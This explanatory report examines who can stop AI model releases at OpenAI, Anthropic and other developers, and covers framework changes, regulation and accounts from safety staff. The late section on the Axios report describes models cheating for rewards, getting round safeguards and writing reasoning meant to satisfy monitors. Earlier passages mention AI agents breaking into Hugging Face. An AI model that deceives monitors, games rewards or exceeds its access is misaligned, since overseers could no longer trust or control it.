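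Reputation could be the strongest of the three. If Anthropic's directors believed that an accident would destroy the company, they would expect an accident to cost it $1.1 trillion rather than $20 billion. The delay would then pay for itself if it cut the chance of an accident by 0.024 percentage points, and the company would be more cautious than the $200 billion of harm to society justified.

So far, customers haven't punished accidents nearly that severely. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In October, according to Outlook India, the states suing OpenAI still said ChatGPT had nearly half of the American market. ChatGPT's users may have seen no reason to leave, because the break-in did them little visible harm. A company that expects the same reaction to its next accident will value its reputation at far less than $1.1 trillion.

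## Who can stop a release, according to company documents

When a safety review goes badly, someone needs the authority, or decision right, to stop the model's release. A group with the right to approve must agree before a launch, so the model stays inside the company if the group does nothing. A board with the right to reverse must step in to stop the model from shipping. Many people whom companies call reviewers have neither right and can only recommend.

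Safety frameworks, charters and prospectuses show who formally holds these rights, but not whether anyone uses them. A chief executive who always follows the safety team's advice can work under the same rules as one who never does.

### From test results to a launch at OpenAI

In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set out five steps:

1. Testers run automated tests on every model the framework covers and write up the results in a Capabilities Report.
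2. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or attacks by human experts.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reads the Safeguards Report. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the protections too weak and propose tighter conditions.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, decides whether to launch and accepts whatever risk remains.
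5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and reverse it.

OpenAI's advisory group has no veto. OpenAI said its leaders can decide without the group, which can't "filibuster". The leaders also appoint the members for one-year terms and choose the chair, who settles any disagreement inside the group. A member who kept advising against launches would need to be reappointed by the people who wanted to launch. OpenAI also told the group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That instruction is reasonable, but it encourages the group to recommend changing a launch rather than stopping it.

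The testers rank lower in the company. After reports in August 2026 that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, a spokesperson said that the leaders for cyber, biological and self-improvement risks report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Jain publicly explained why OpenAI had held back GPT‑6.1 Astra, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported. Under the framework, though, the decision belonged to Sam Altman or someone he had chosen.

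OpenAI employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, excluding highly sensitive information. Staff could therefore find out if leaders had overruled the group. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments but not the group's recommendation, so the public probably wouldn't find out.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the advisory group reviews every deployment in scope. In a November 2026 blog post, OpenAI wrote only that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group. The post doesn't amend the framework, and "may" could refer to decisions outside it, such as those made during training. But outsiders can't tell from the post which decisions the group reviews.

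### The committee above the chief executive

OpenAI's board has been able to reverse executives' release decisions since December 2023. It could hold back a model even if executives had judged it safe, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse CEO decisions*. At that time, the advisory group was to send its reports to both the executives and the board. Under the 2025 version of the plan, the group's recommendations go to the executives, while the board committee gets "visibility into processes" and can demand reports. Directors may now have to ask for reports they would once have received automatically.

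OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* reported that it became an independent oversight committee that September, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the article, the committee could delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. It is now part of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business.

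Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by some critics of OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, describes this committee as "supposedly" having an effective right of approval, including over the release of models. The Preparedness Framework gives it a weaker power, because its directors have to learn of a launch, disagree with it and then act. If they are slow, the model reaches the public first. They could still have it withdrawn, since OpenAI runs its main models on computers it controls, but that wouldn't undo any harm in the meantime.

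Not For Private Gain also points to a concession OpenAI made during the conversion. In safety and security decisions, the corporation's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors must balance the two. On paper, OpenAI's directors have the stricter duty, although Anthropic is better known for its unusual governance.

### Anthropic's two approvers

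Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, two people decide whether to release a model. They are the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Staff send them a report on what the model can do and, if the model is dangerous enough, another on the safeguards. If the two choose to go ahead, they first show their decision and the evidence to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that elects most of the directors.

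This notice gives the board and the Trust a chance to object, but the policy doesn't require their consent. The board can still overrule Amodei, as any board can overrule a chief executive. It also approves changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since 2024, most recently in August 2026.

On a plain reading, the Responsible Scaling Officer can block a release by withholding approval, which no safety reviewer at OpenAI can do. But Jared Kaplan, who took the post in October 2024, is also a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, and his shares give him a reason to approve launches. The prospectus lists about 242 million shares in his name, according to The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and they were worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder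 LLC'* reports that the co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave Kaplan with about $4 billion. Still, a co-founder can probably refuse the chief executive more safely than a safety manager the chief executive hired.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

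### Who votes on what

Anthropic has five classes of shares, only one of which is for sale to the public. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and thezvi describe the classes as follows.

| Class | Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires a vote |
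| F | A company called Founder LLC, for the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |

Class F is a single share whose weight changes so that it always has 50.1% of the vote. If all the other shares together have *V* votes, it has *F* votes, where

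*F* ÷ (*F* + *V*) = 0.501, which gives *F* ≈ 1.004 × *V*.

If Anthropic sells another billion Class A shares, *V* rises and *F* rises with it, so new investors can't dilute the founders' control. Amodei shares this power with the other founders. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority normally decides, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of Class A holders. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the company waits another 450 days and then takes the share back.

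The Trust had control in Anthropic's first confidential draft, and a later amendment added the founders' Class F share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason was that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing as quoted by The Straits Times. Without the share, public investors could have gained much more say over the board seats that the Trust doesn't fill.

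The founders' day-to-day power over releases comes from their jobs as executives. Their 50.1% lets them elect the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose and defeat shareholder proposals, but shareholders don't vote on whether to launch a model.

### What the Trust can do about a release

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. The lawyers who drafted the arrangement wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful, perhaps soon. The Trust's power grew in stages, and it can now choose four of the seven directors.

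NDTV Profit pointed out that the trustees can't dismiss Amodei. They also don't run the company or set its strategy. To stop a release he favoured, they would have to persuade at least four directors to overrule him. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace the ones they had chosen and ask again, but the release could easily happen before they finished. The Trust's best chance to affect releases comes earlier, when it can pick directors who are willing to refuse one.

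Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, thinks the Trust still looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has a background in global health. That may not matter much if the trustees mainly judge whether directors are independent and sensible, but it matters more if they have to decide whether a test result is alarming.

### Can the founders and employees overrule the Trust?

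Mowshowitz also concluded from the public filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust keeps its power only as long as they allow it, even though it is meant to be independent of the company.

Accounts of the prospectus support part of this. The founders can't do it with their 50.1% alone, because that share has no vote on the directors the Trust elects. Employees' Class E shares do carry votes on some special matters, and separate conditions apply to amending the rules for the Trust's own share, according to Libnanews, which doesn't give the majority required. Anthropic also disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe in case the Trust didn't work as intended.

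Mowshowitz is probably right if "overrule" means changing or removing the Trust's powers, but there is no sign that founders and employees could vote down a particular decision by the directors, such as a refusal to release a model. A listed company would also find it hard to change the Trust's powers quietly.

Employees might not side with the founders in such a fight. Mowshowitz notes that Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares employees have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes have therefore promised to give away a lot of money, and some of them may care more about Anthropic's mission than about its next launch.

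### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large developers' frameworks say much less about who decides. The details here come from their 2025 versions.

Google DeepMind comes closest to giving a governance body the right to approve releases. Once a model reaches one of the company's dangerous capability levels, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. The model can go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the argument adequate. The company's framework names several councils that might do this, all within Google, so their independence depends on who sits on them.

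At Microsoft, staff send a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, who make the final decision or delegate it. Microsoft also shared a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, and once tested a model in India without that board's approval. At Meta, senior executives decide after a review by internal and sometimes external experts. Meta's framework bars them from releasing a model that remains high-risk, but they also judge whether a model is high-risk. xAI wrote that it intended to name a "risk owner" for each major risk, and described no separate body with the power to refuse a launch.

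### What outside assessors can see and publish

No outside assessor at OpenAI or Anthropic can block a model's release. Assessors can publish their findings, but the terms of their access determine how much they can tell the public.

OpenAI's four embedded assessors have different tasks. METR, which has also reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will check whether models could secretly work against their developers.

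*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out the terms Apollo has published for its work inside OpenAI. Six Apollo staff will work there for four months and write two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

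These terms would make it hard for OpenAI to hide a bad test result. They offer less protection to an employee who tells Apollo that executives ignored a warning, because Apollo might find no other evidence of the conversation. OpenAI said in a statement to NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment.

The table compares the six companies. The last column refers to California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

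| Company | Formal veto | Reporting line | If reviewers disagree | Outside access | Publication duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate; board committee can reverse | Testers report to head of safety; leaders appoint advisory group | Group's chair settles it; leaders can overrule | Four assessors with limited access | SB 53, EU Code, own framework |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board can overrule | Officer is a co-founder | Either can withhold approval, on a plain reading | Has promised employee-like access | SB 53, EU Code, own risk reports |
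| Google DeepMind | An internal council | Councils sit inside Google | Council judges the safety case | At company's choice | SB 53, EU Code |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or delegates | Staff recommend to officers | Officers decide | At company's choice | EU Code, own framework |
| Meta | Senior decision-makers | Experts advise them | Senior decision-makers decide | At company's choice | SB 53, AI Act; did not sign the Code |
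| xAI | No separate body named | Risk owners for major risks | No procedure described | At company's choice | SB 53, Code's safety chapter only |

### How OpenAI changed its rules

Under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, testers scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical with safeguards in place. OpenAI could deploy only models that scored medium or below, and could continue developing only those that scored high or below, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023).

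The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped the low and medium levels. OpenAI can now deploy a model with High capability once it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI said, fairly, that rerunning capability tests with safeguards switched on was a flawed way to judge them, and that it would assess each safeguard directly instead. Both versions let OpenAI release a dangerous model if the protections work, but the new one relies more on judgement. Under the old version, an outsider could have caught OpenAI deploying a model it had scored high, whereas it is much harder to prove that safeguards weren't sufficient under the new one.

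OpenAI also moved persuasion, such as the mass production of political propaganda, out of the framework because it didn't fit the new definition of severe harm. The company said it would handle that risk through its usage policies and investigations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company had quietly narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models (those trained further for a particular task). The framework now mentions such testing for models whose weights OpenAI will release. The list of changes at the back of the document doesn't include this one.

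The most disputed change was the clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk system with weaker safeguards. The clause applies only to the kind of risk in question. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

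OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards achieve less once someone else offers the same dangerous capability without them. If a free model already explains how to make a pathogen, blocking the question on ChatGPT protects fewer people. Critics replied that each company could use another's carelessness to justify its own, and that standards would fall to those of the worst developer. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival only partly answers them, because if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet it. The condition on overall risk is the stronger limit, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition.

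Anthropic reserved this option before OpenAI did. A footnote in its October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards in a similar situation if it acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy graded models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a system based on laboratory biosafety levels, and required stronger protections at each higher level. If a model's abilities outran the protections, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", as quoted in itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. One longtime critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the sirens.

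Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 before training a model that reached ASL-3. By May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, it had dropped that promise. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in distinct levels, so it made more sense to review the whole list of thresholds each time it raised its protections. Critics objected that the promise was meant to keep the company from writing the rules for a dangerous model while under pressure to release it. They also complained that Anthropic's public summary of changes omitted this one. About a week before the launch, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against certain sophisticated insiders.

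Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, removed the pledge to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the strictest measures are mostly recommendations for the industry. In place of the pledge, it promised a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. It would still consider a delay if it was leading AI development and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

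Kaplan argued that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while its competitors raced ahead. The company added that the tests were often too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Chris Painter of METR worried that, without clear thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without any single moment that alerts people to it.

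Anthropic already had rivals when it wrote the pledge, so competition should not have been a surprise. The pledge was valuable because it applied even when a pause would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it once a pause would have hurt badly. But the board could always amend the policy, so the policy never bound the company as firmly as the employees' metaphor implied. A company can also slow down without a written pledge, since Anthropic's six-week training delay came after it dropped this one.

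### What California's law makes binding

Until 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. SB 53, which took effect that January, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must also:

- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with their reasons
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it
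- report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk
- let certain safety employees report serious dangers without retaliation.

A company can still weaken its framework, but it would break the law if it did so without disclosing the change. The law doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, give a safety team a veto, or let California block a release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to ETV Bharat, or about $1 million every 13 minutes. The fine matters less than the risk of a court publicly finding that the company broke its own safety rules.

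In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, saying that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported.

Companies can also partly choose which promises become binding. OpenAI, like Anthropic, has a compliance framework separate from its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published the compliance framework in May 2026 and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Breaching the Preparedness Framework alone might therefore not violate SB 53.

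OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is stricter than its Preparedness Framework in one respect. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold. OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, and to record why it considers the risk acceptable. But the company decides what is acceptable, and the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who makes deployment decisions, so the chief executive has the same power to decide under both.

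### What the EU can enforce

Under the EU Code, a developer must define in advance the level of risk it will accept and must not put a model that exceeds that level on the European market. It has to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining its decision, and usually has to bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI has made the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing these risks in Europe. The company must also consider every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs updating.

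Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act is law, so Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements some other way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% would be about $1.2 billion. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

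That gives the Commission direct power to take a model away from customers, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Trust don't have. SB 53 gives American officials no such power, though the US government achieved much the same effect in June 2026, when it used export restrictions to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

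## What staff and researchers report from inside companies

When safety staff have no veto, they and their colleagues know whether executives listen to them, but governance documents can't show it. Since the late 2010s, researchers have interviewed people doing ethics work at technology companies, mostly on fairness, privacy and transparency. More recently, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have spoken publicly.

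Four studies cover the earlier period. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with "ethics owners", people whose companies had made them responsible for ethics. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examines what helped or hindered such work. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines how ethics workers dealt with product teams. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports what software engineers of all kinds said they did when a project troubled them.

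| Study | Who took part | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 people at companies with over 1,000 employees and a base in California | Interviews and fieldwork |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the US | Interviews in late 2019, then a conference workshop |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, including four outside ethics work | Interviews, and about 40 hours observing talks and webinars in 2022 |
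| Widder and colleagues | 115 software engineers on six continents | Survey in 2022, with 21 follow-up interviews |

These samples are small, and the companies weren't building anything like today's frontier models. But the interviewees describe much the same obstacles, several of which could exist at any company that launches products quickly.

### Persuasion without authority

Most of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed found product teams friendly, but they couldn't require a team to change anything before a launch, and senior managers rarely did so for them. A former engineer said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when the team got in the way of a launch.

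The interviewees relied on tact. One man asked around to find out who had the most influence on a product team so that he could get that person to attend when he presented his results. A woman said she had to message engineers to get anything done but couldn't message them too often. The interviewees tended to work closely with teams that cared and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or annoyed. This is an understandable use of limited time, but the least careful teams may get the least scrutiny as a result.

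A director at a large technology company told researchers he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He said that each product team had its own standards and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias.

Eleven of the 26 people interviewed by Rakova and colleagues did safety work on top of their official duties. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release. People at the researchers' workshop recommended giving staff at different levels veto power.

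OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in a better position than these workers were because it has written procedures and reports directly to the company's leaders. But it has no veto either, so it still has to persuade the people who want to launch.

### Deadlines and targets

In the companies Ali and colleagues studied, product managers controlled the time and money, and executives set launch dates partly to satisfy investors. One interviewee said the typical response to her suggestions was "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch", though she didn't think anyone was hostile.

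Teams often asked for an ethics review after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when even a good suggestion was an obstacle. Interviewees had much better experiences when they were consulted while the team was still deciding what to build, because their advice could change the design without delaying anything. OpenAI now reviews models during training, which should help if the reviewers' advice counts at that stage.

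Performance targets made matters worse. Companies judged teams and decided promotions by numbers such as revenue or monthly users. An intern's job at a company that made its money from engagement was to show when it should slow its product down for safety. He had to prove that the company would lose more money if it didn't slow down than if it did. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

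That is a much harder standard than the one applied to the launch itself, because the harm a successful precaution prevents never happens and so can't be counted.

Engineers also wanted a number to aim for. When ethics workers recommended tools for measuring fairness, some engineers asked whether the passing score was 80% or 85%, and there was often no good answer. The thresholds in a safety framework partly solve this, because a tester can point to a published rule instead of arguing the case from scratch. They help less when test results are ambiguous. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it said that results often were.

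Metcalf and colleagues worried that procedures could also make people too comfortable. They drew on Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986. Vaughan found that NASA's engineers and managers had followed their risk procedures responsibly, but gradually came to accept warning signs because earlier flights had survived them. A founder of Gladstone AI, a firm that studied AI risks for the US State Department, made a similar point about frontier developers in TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*. He compared releasing ever larger models without disaster to surviving a round of Russian roulette and deciding to play again.

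### Reorganisations

Technology companies often reorganize their teams. Ali and colleagues reported that the intern who had to measure the value of slowing down had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects people had already tried. Other interviewees lost contacts they had spent a long time building.

This hurts safety staff more than most employees. Influence that rests on a good relationship with one product manager disappears when that manager moves, whereas a formal veto survives a reorganisation as long as the position that holds it does.

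### Moral concerns in business terms

People without authority often present a moral concern as a business one. A PhD student who had worked at several companies told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. She told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product." An ethics owner told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics never makes a company money but "can save you a lot of money". Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed raised the risk of bad publicity, asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative newsroom ProPublica found out.

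One researcher in the study by Widder and colleagues worried that his team's facial identification system, which worked out who was in a picture, would be used for surveillance. He persuaded his managers to build a tool that only checked whether two pictures showed the same person, by arguing that the team was too short of staff for the harder project.

That company's records would show a staffing decision and no sign of an ethical objection. An employee's concern about harm caused the change, but the change would still fail the test that a dated safety finding must come before it. Even people with access to internal documents therefore probably miss some of the influence of safety staff. Metcalf and colleagues noted that successes are also missed because companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch.

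Business arguments work best when the concern is small. Widder and colleagues found that concerns were harder to resolve the more they challenged what the organisation wanted. When an engineer reported a possible error in simulations of construction cranes, the company welcomed the report, investigated and found a data-entry mistake. The same engineer objected to rounding property coordinates because it would wrongly deny some people insurance. He proposed a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary. The client refused, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising his concern, because it was about the company's whole business.

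Frontier developers probably have the same range of problems. A tester who finds that a coding agent deletes users' files can easily argue that fixing the problem will improve the product, but a researcher who thinks the company shouldn't be building superintelligence can't present that objection as a product improvement.

### What newer studies add

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research. It found progress since the earlier studies, in which fairness testing usually depended on a motivated individual or followed a public scandal. Since 2023, more companies have had dedicated roles and regular procedures, and some employees' performance targets now include good documentation.

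More than 120 of 161 papers reported that companies gave safety and ethics work lower priority than other AI development. Leaders resisted this work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Some companies had created review boards, but these often lacked clear authority. Safety and ethics staff had more success when customers asked for their work or when a new law was coming. This suggests that California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act may strengthen safety staff even if regulators never impose a fine.

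Many of the researchers set out to study obstacles and mostly interviewed people who faced them, so the 120 papers, about three quarters of the total, don't show that three quarters of companies neglect the work. Deng and colleagues also found that few of the studies focused on generative AI, and called for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

Researchers can interview AI company staff about deployment decisions. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews from August and September 2025 in which current and former research scientists at frontier companies were asked about them. The interviews were mainly about whether AI will take over AI research, though, and most of what the public knows about safety staff at these companies still comes from people who resigned or talked to reporters.

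### Superalignment and other closed teams at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised it a large share of the company's computing power. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it and moved its remaining members to other groups.

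Leike said that safety culture had taken a "backseat" to new products, as TIME's *Two Former OpenAI Employees On the Need for Whistleblower Protections* reported. He also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman the previous November, didn't publicly explain his departure.

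Leike's account is strong evidence about priorities, because he ran the team and Altman accepted part of the criticism. It is weaker evidence about release decisions, because Superalignment did long-term research and didn't review products. A shortage of computing power would have slowed the team's work on controlling future models without necessarily changing the next launch.

OpenAI has closed other teams since. In October 2024, when Miles Brundage left, it disbanded the AGI Readiness team he led, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI. In February 2026 it broke up its Mission Alignment team, which explained the company's mission to staff and the public. It called this a routine reorganisation. That summer, OpenAI denied reports that it had also disbanded its Preparedness team.

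A team's work can continue after a company closes the team. Safety researchers who join product teams may get involved earlier, as the ethics workers in the interview studies wanted. They may also lose their own budget and a manager who can back them against a product manager. Outsiders could judge a closure much better if the company said who had taken over each of the team's tasks and whether those people could still take a concern to the chief executive.

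### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted his posts, in which he also wrote that many executives and senior researchers are afraid in private but choose calmer words for the press. Fortune (2026) reported that he accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself. He also urged other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

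Colleagues who hadn't resigned supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Fortune (2026) reported. He said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said researchers have no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

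Hubinger and Marks's support makes Coxon's claim about private fears more credible. Both still worked at Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, so they were unlikely to gain financially from alarming the public. Their support also suggests that at least some Anthropic employees can criticise the industry openly and keep their jobs.

None of this establishes that a safety team tried and failed to stop a particular release. Coxon objected to the whole race, so his criticism could apply even to a company that followed all of its safety team's recommendations on releases. Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned. Coxon may have influenced the timing, but employees of several companies had already asked for a slowdown in July. In a statement attached to their petition, Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, wrote that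 the pace of AI puts pressure on companies "to cut corners on safety".

Resignations are hard to use as evidence because people leave for many reasons. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher left in February 2026, partly to write poetry, and that an OpenAI researcher left the same week, citing ethical concerns.

### The Axios report of 24 November

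By August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a source told Axios there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Mills gave a fuller account in Axios on 24 November, reporting on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic and drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates.

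Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some of those people thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Their two main technical worries were that reinforcement learning can teach a capable model to cheat for its rewards and get round its safeguards, and that models increasingly hide their reasoning. The most advanced models reportedly write explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* adds that in some tests, staff found the models difficult or impossible to control.

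The second worry applies to safety reviews. If reviewers rely partly on a model's written reasoning and that reasoning is misleading, the company could release a dangerous model even if executives follow the reviewers' advice. Giving safety staff more power wouldn't solve that problem.

Multiple employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety and felt that executives had become "out of touch with the severity of safety risks", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. This is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark that senior people worry more. Perhaps Marks was thinking of senior researchers rather than executives, or perhaps executives worry a great deal but launch anyway because of their competitors, which employees might mistake for not understanding the risk.

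OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and pointed to its training delay, as Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported. Neither company directly answered the charge about executives, although OpenAI's decision in September to hold back GPT‑6.1 Astra counts in its favour. The employees were also predicting what executives would do, and a prediction is weaker evidence than an example of executives overruling a safety review.

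Business Today also described a possible compromise, a restricted release in which the companies would offer their most advanced systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story. But even if 24 of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have been less than 0.5% of its roughly 5,300 employees. So more than one or two people clearly share the worry, but we can't tell from the report whether most employees do.

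### What it costs to speak

In 2024, former OpenAI employees had a strong financial reason not to criticise the company. It asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused risked losing their shares. TIME interviewed William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team who had signed. He thought speaking out might cost him shares worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, refused to sign and believed he was giving up a similar sum.

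After Vox published a story about OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, the company said it wouldn't take back shares from people who criticised it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn" regulators, directors and the public. OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and that it would keep engaging with governments and others. But Saunders and Kokotajlo said broad confidentiality agreements still made it risky to speak. Criticising a company's priorities may break only a non-disparagement agreement, but revealing test results, which outsiders most need to judge a release, could break a confidentiality agreement.

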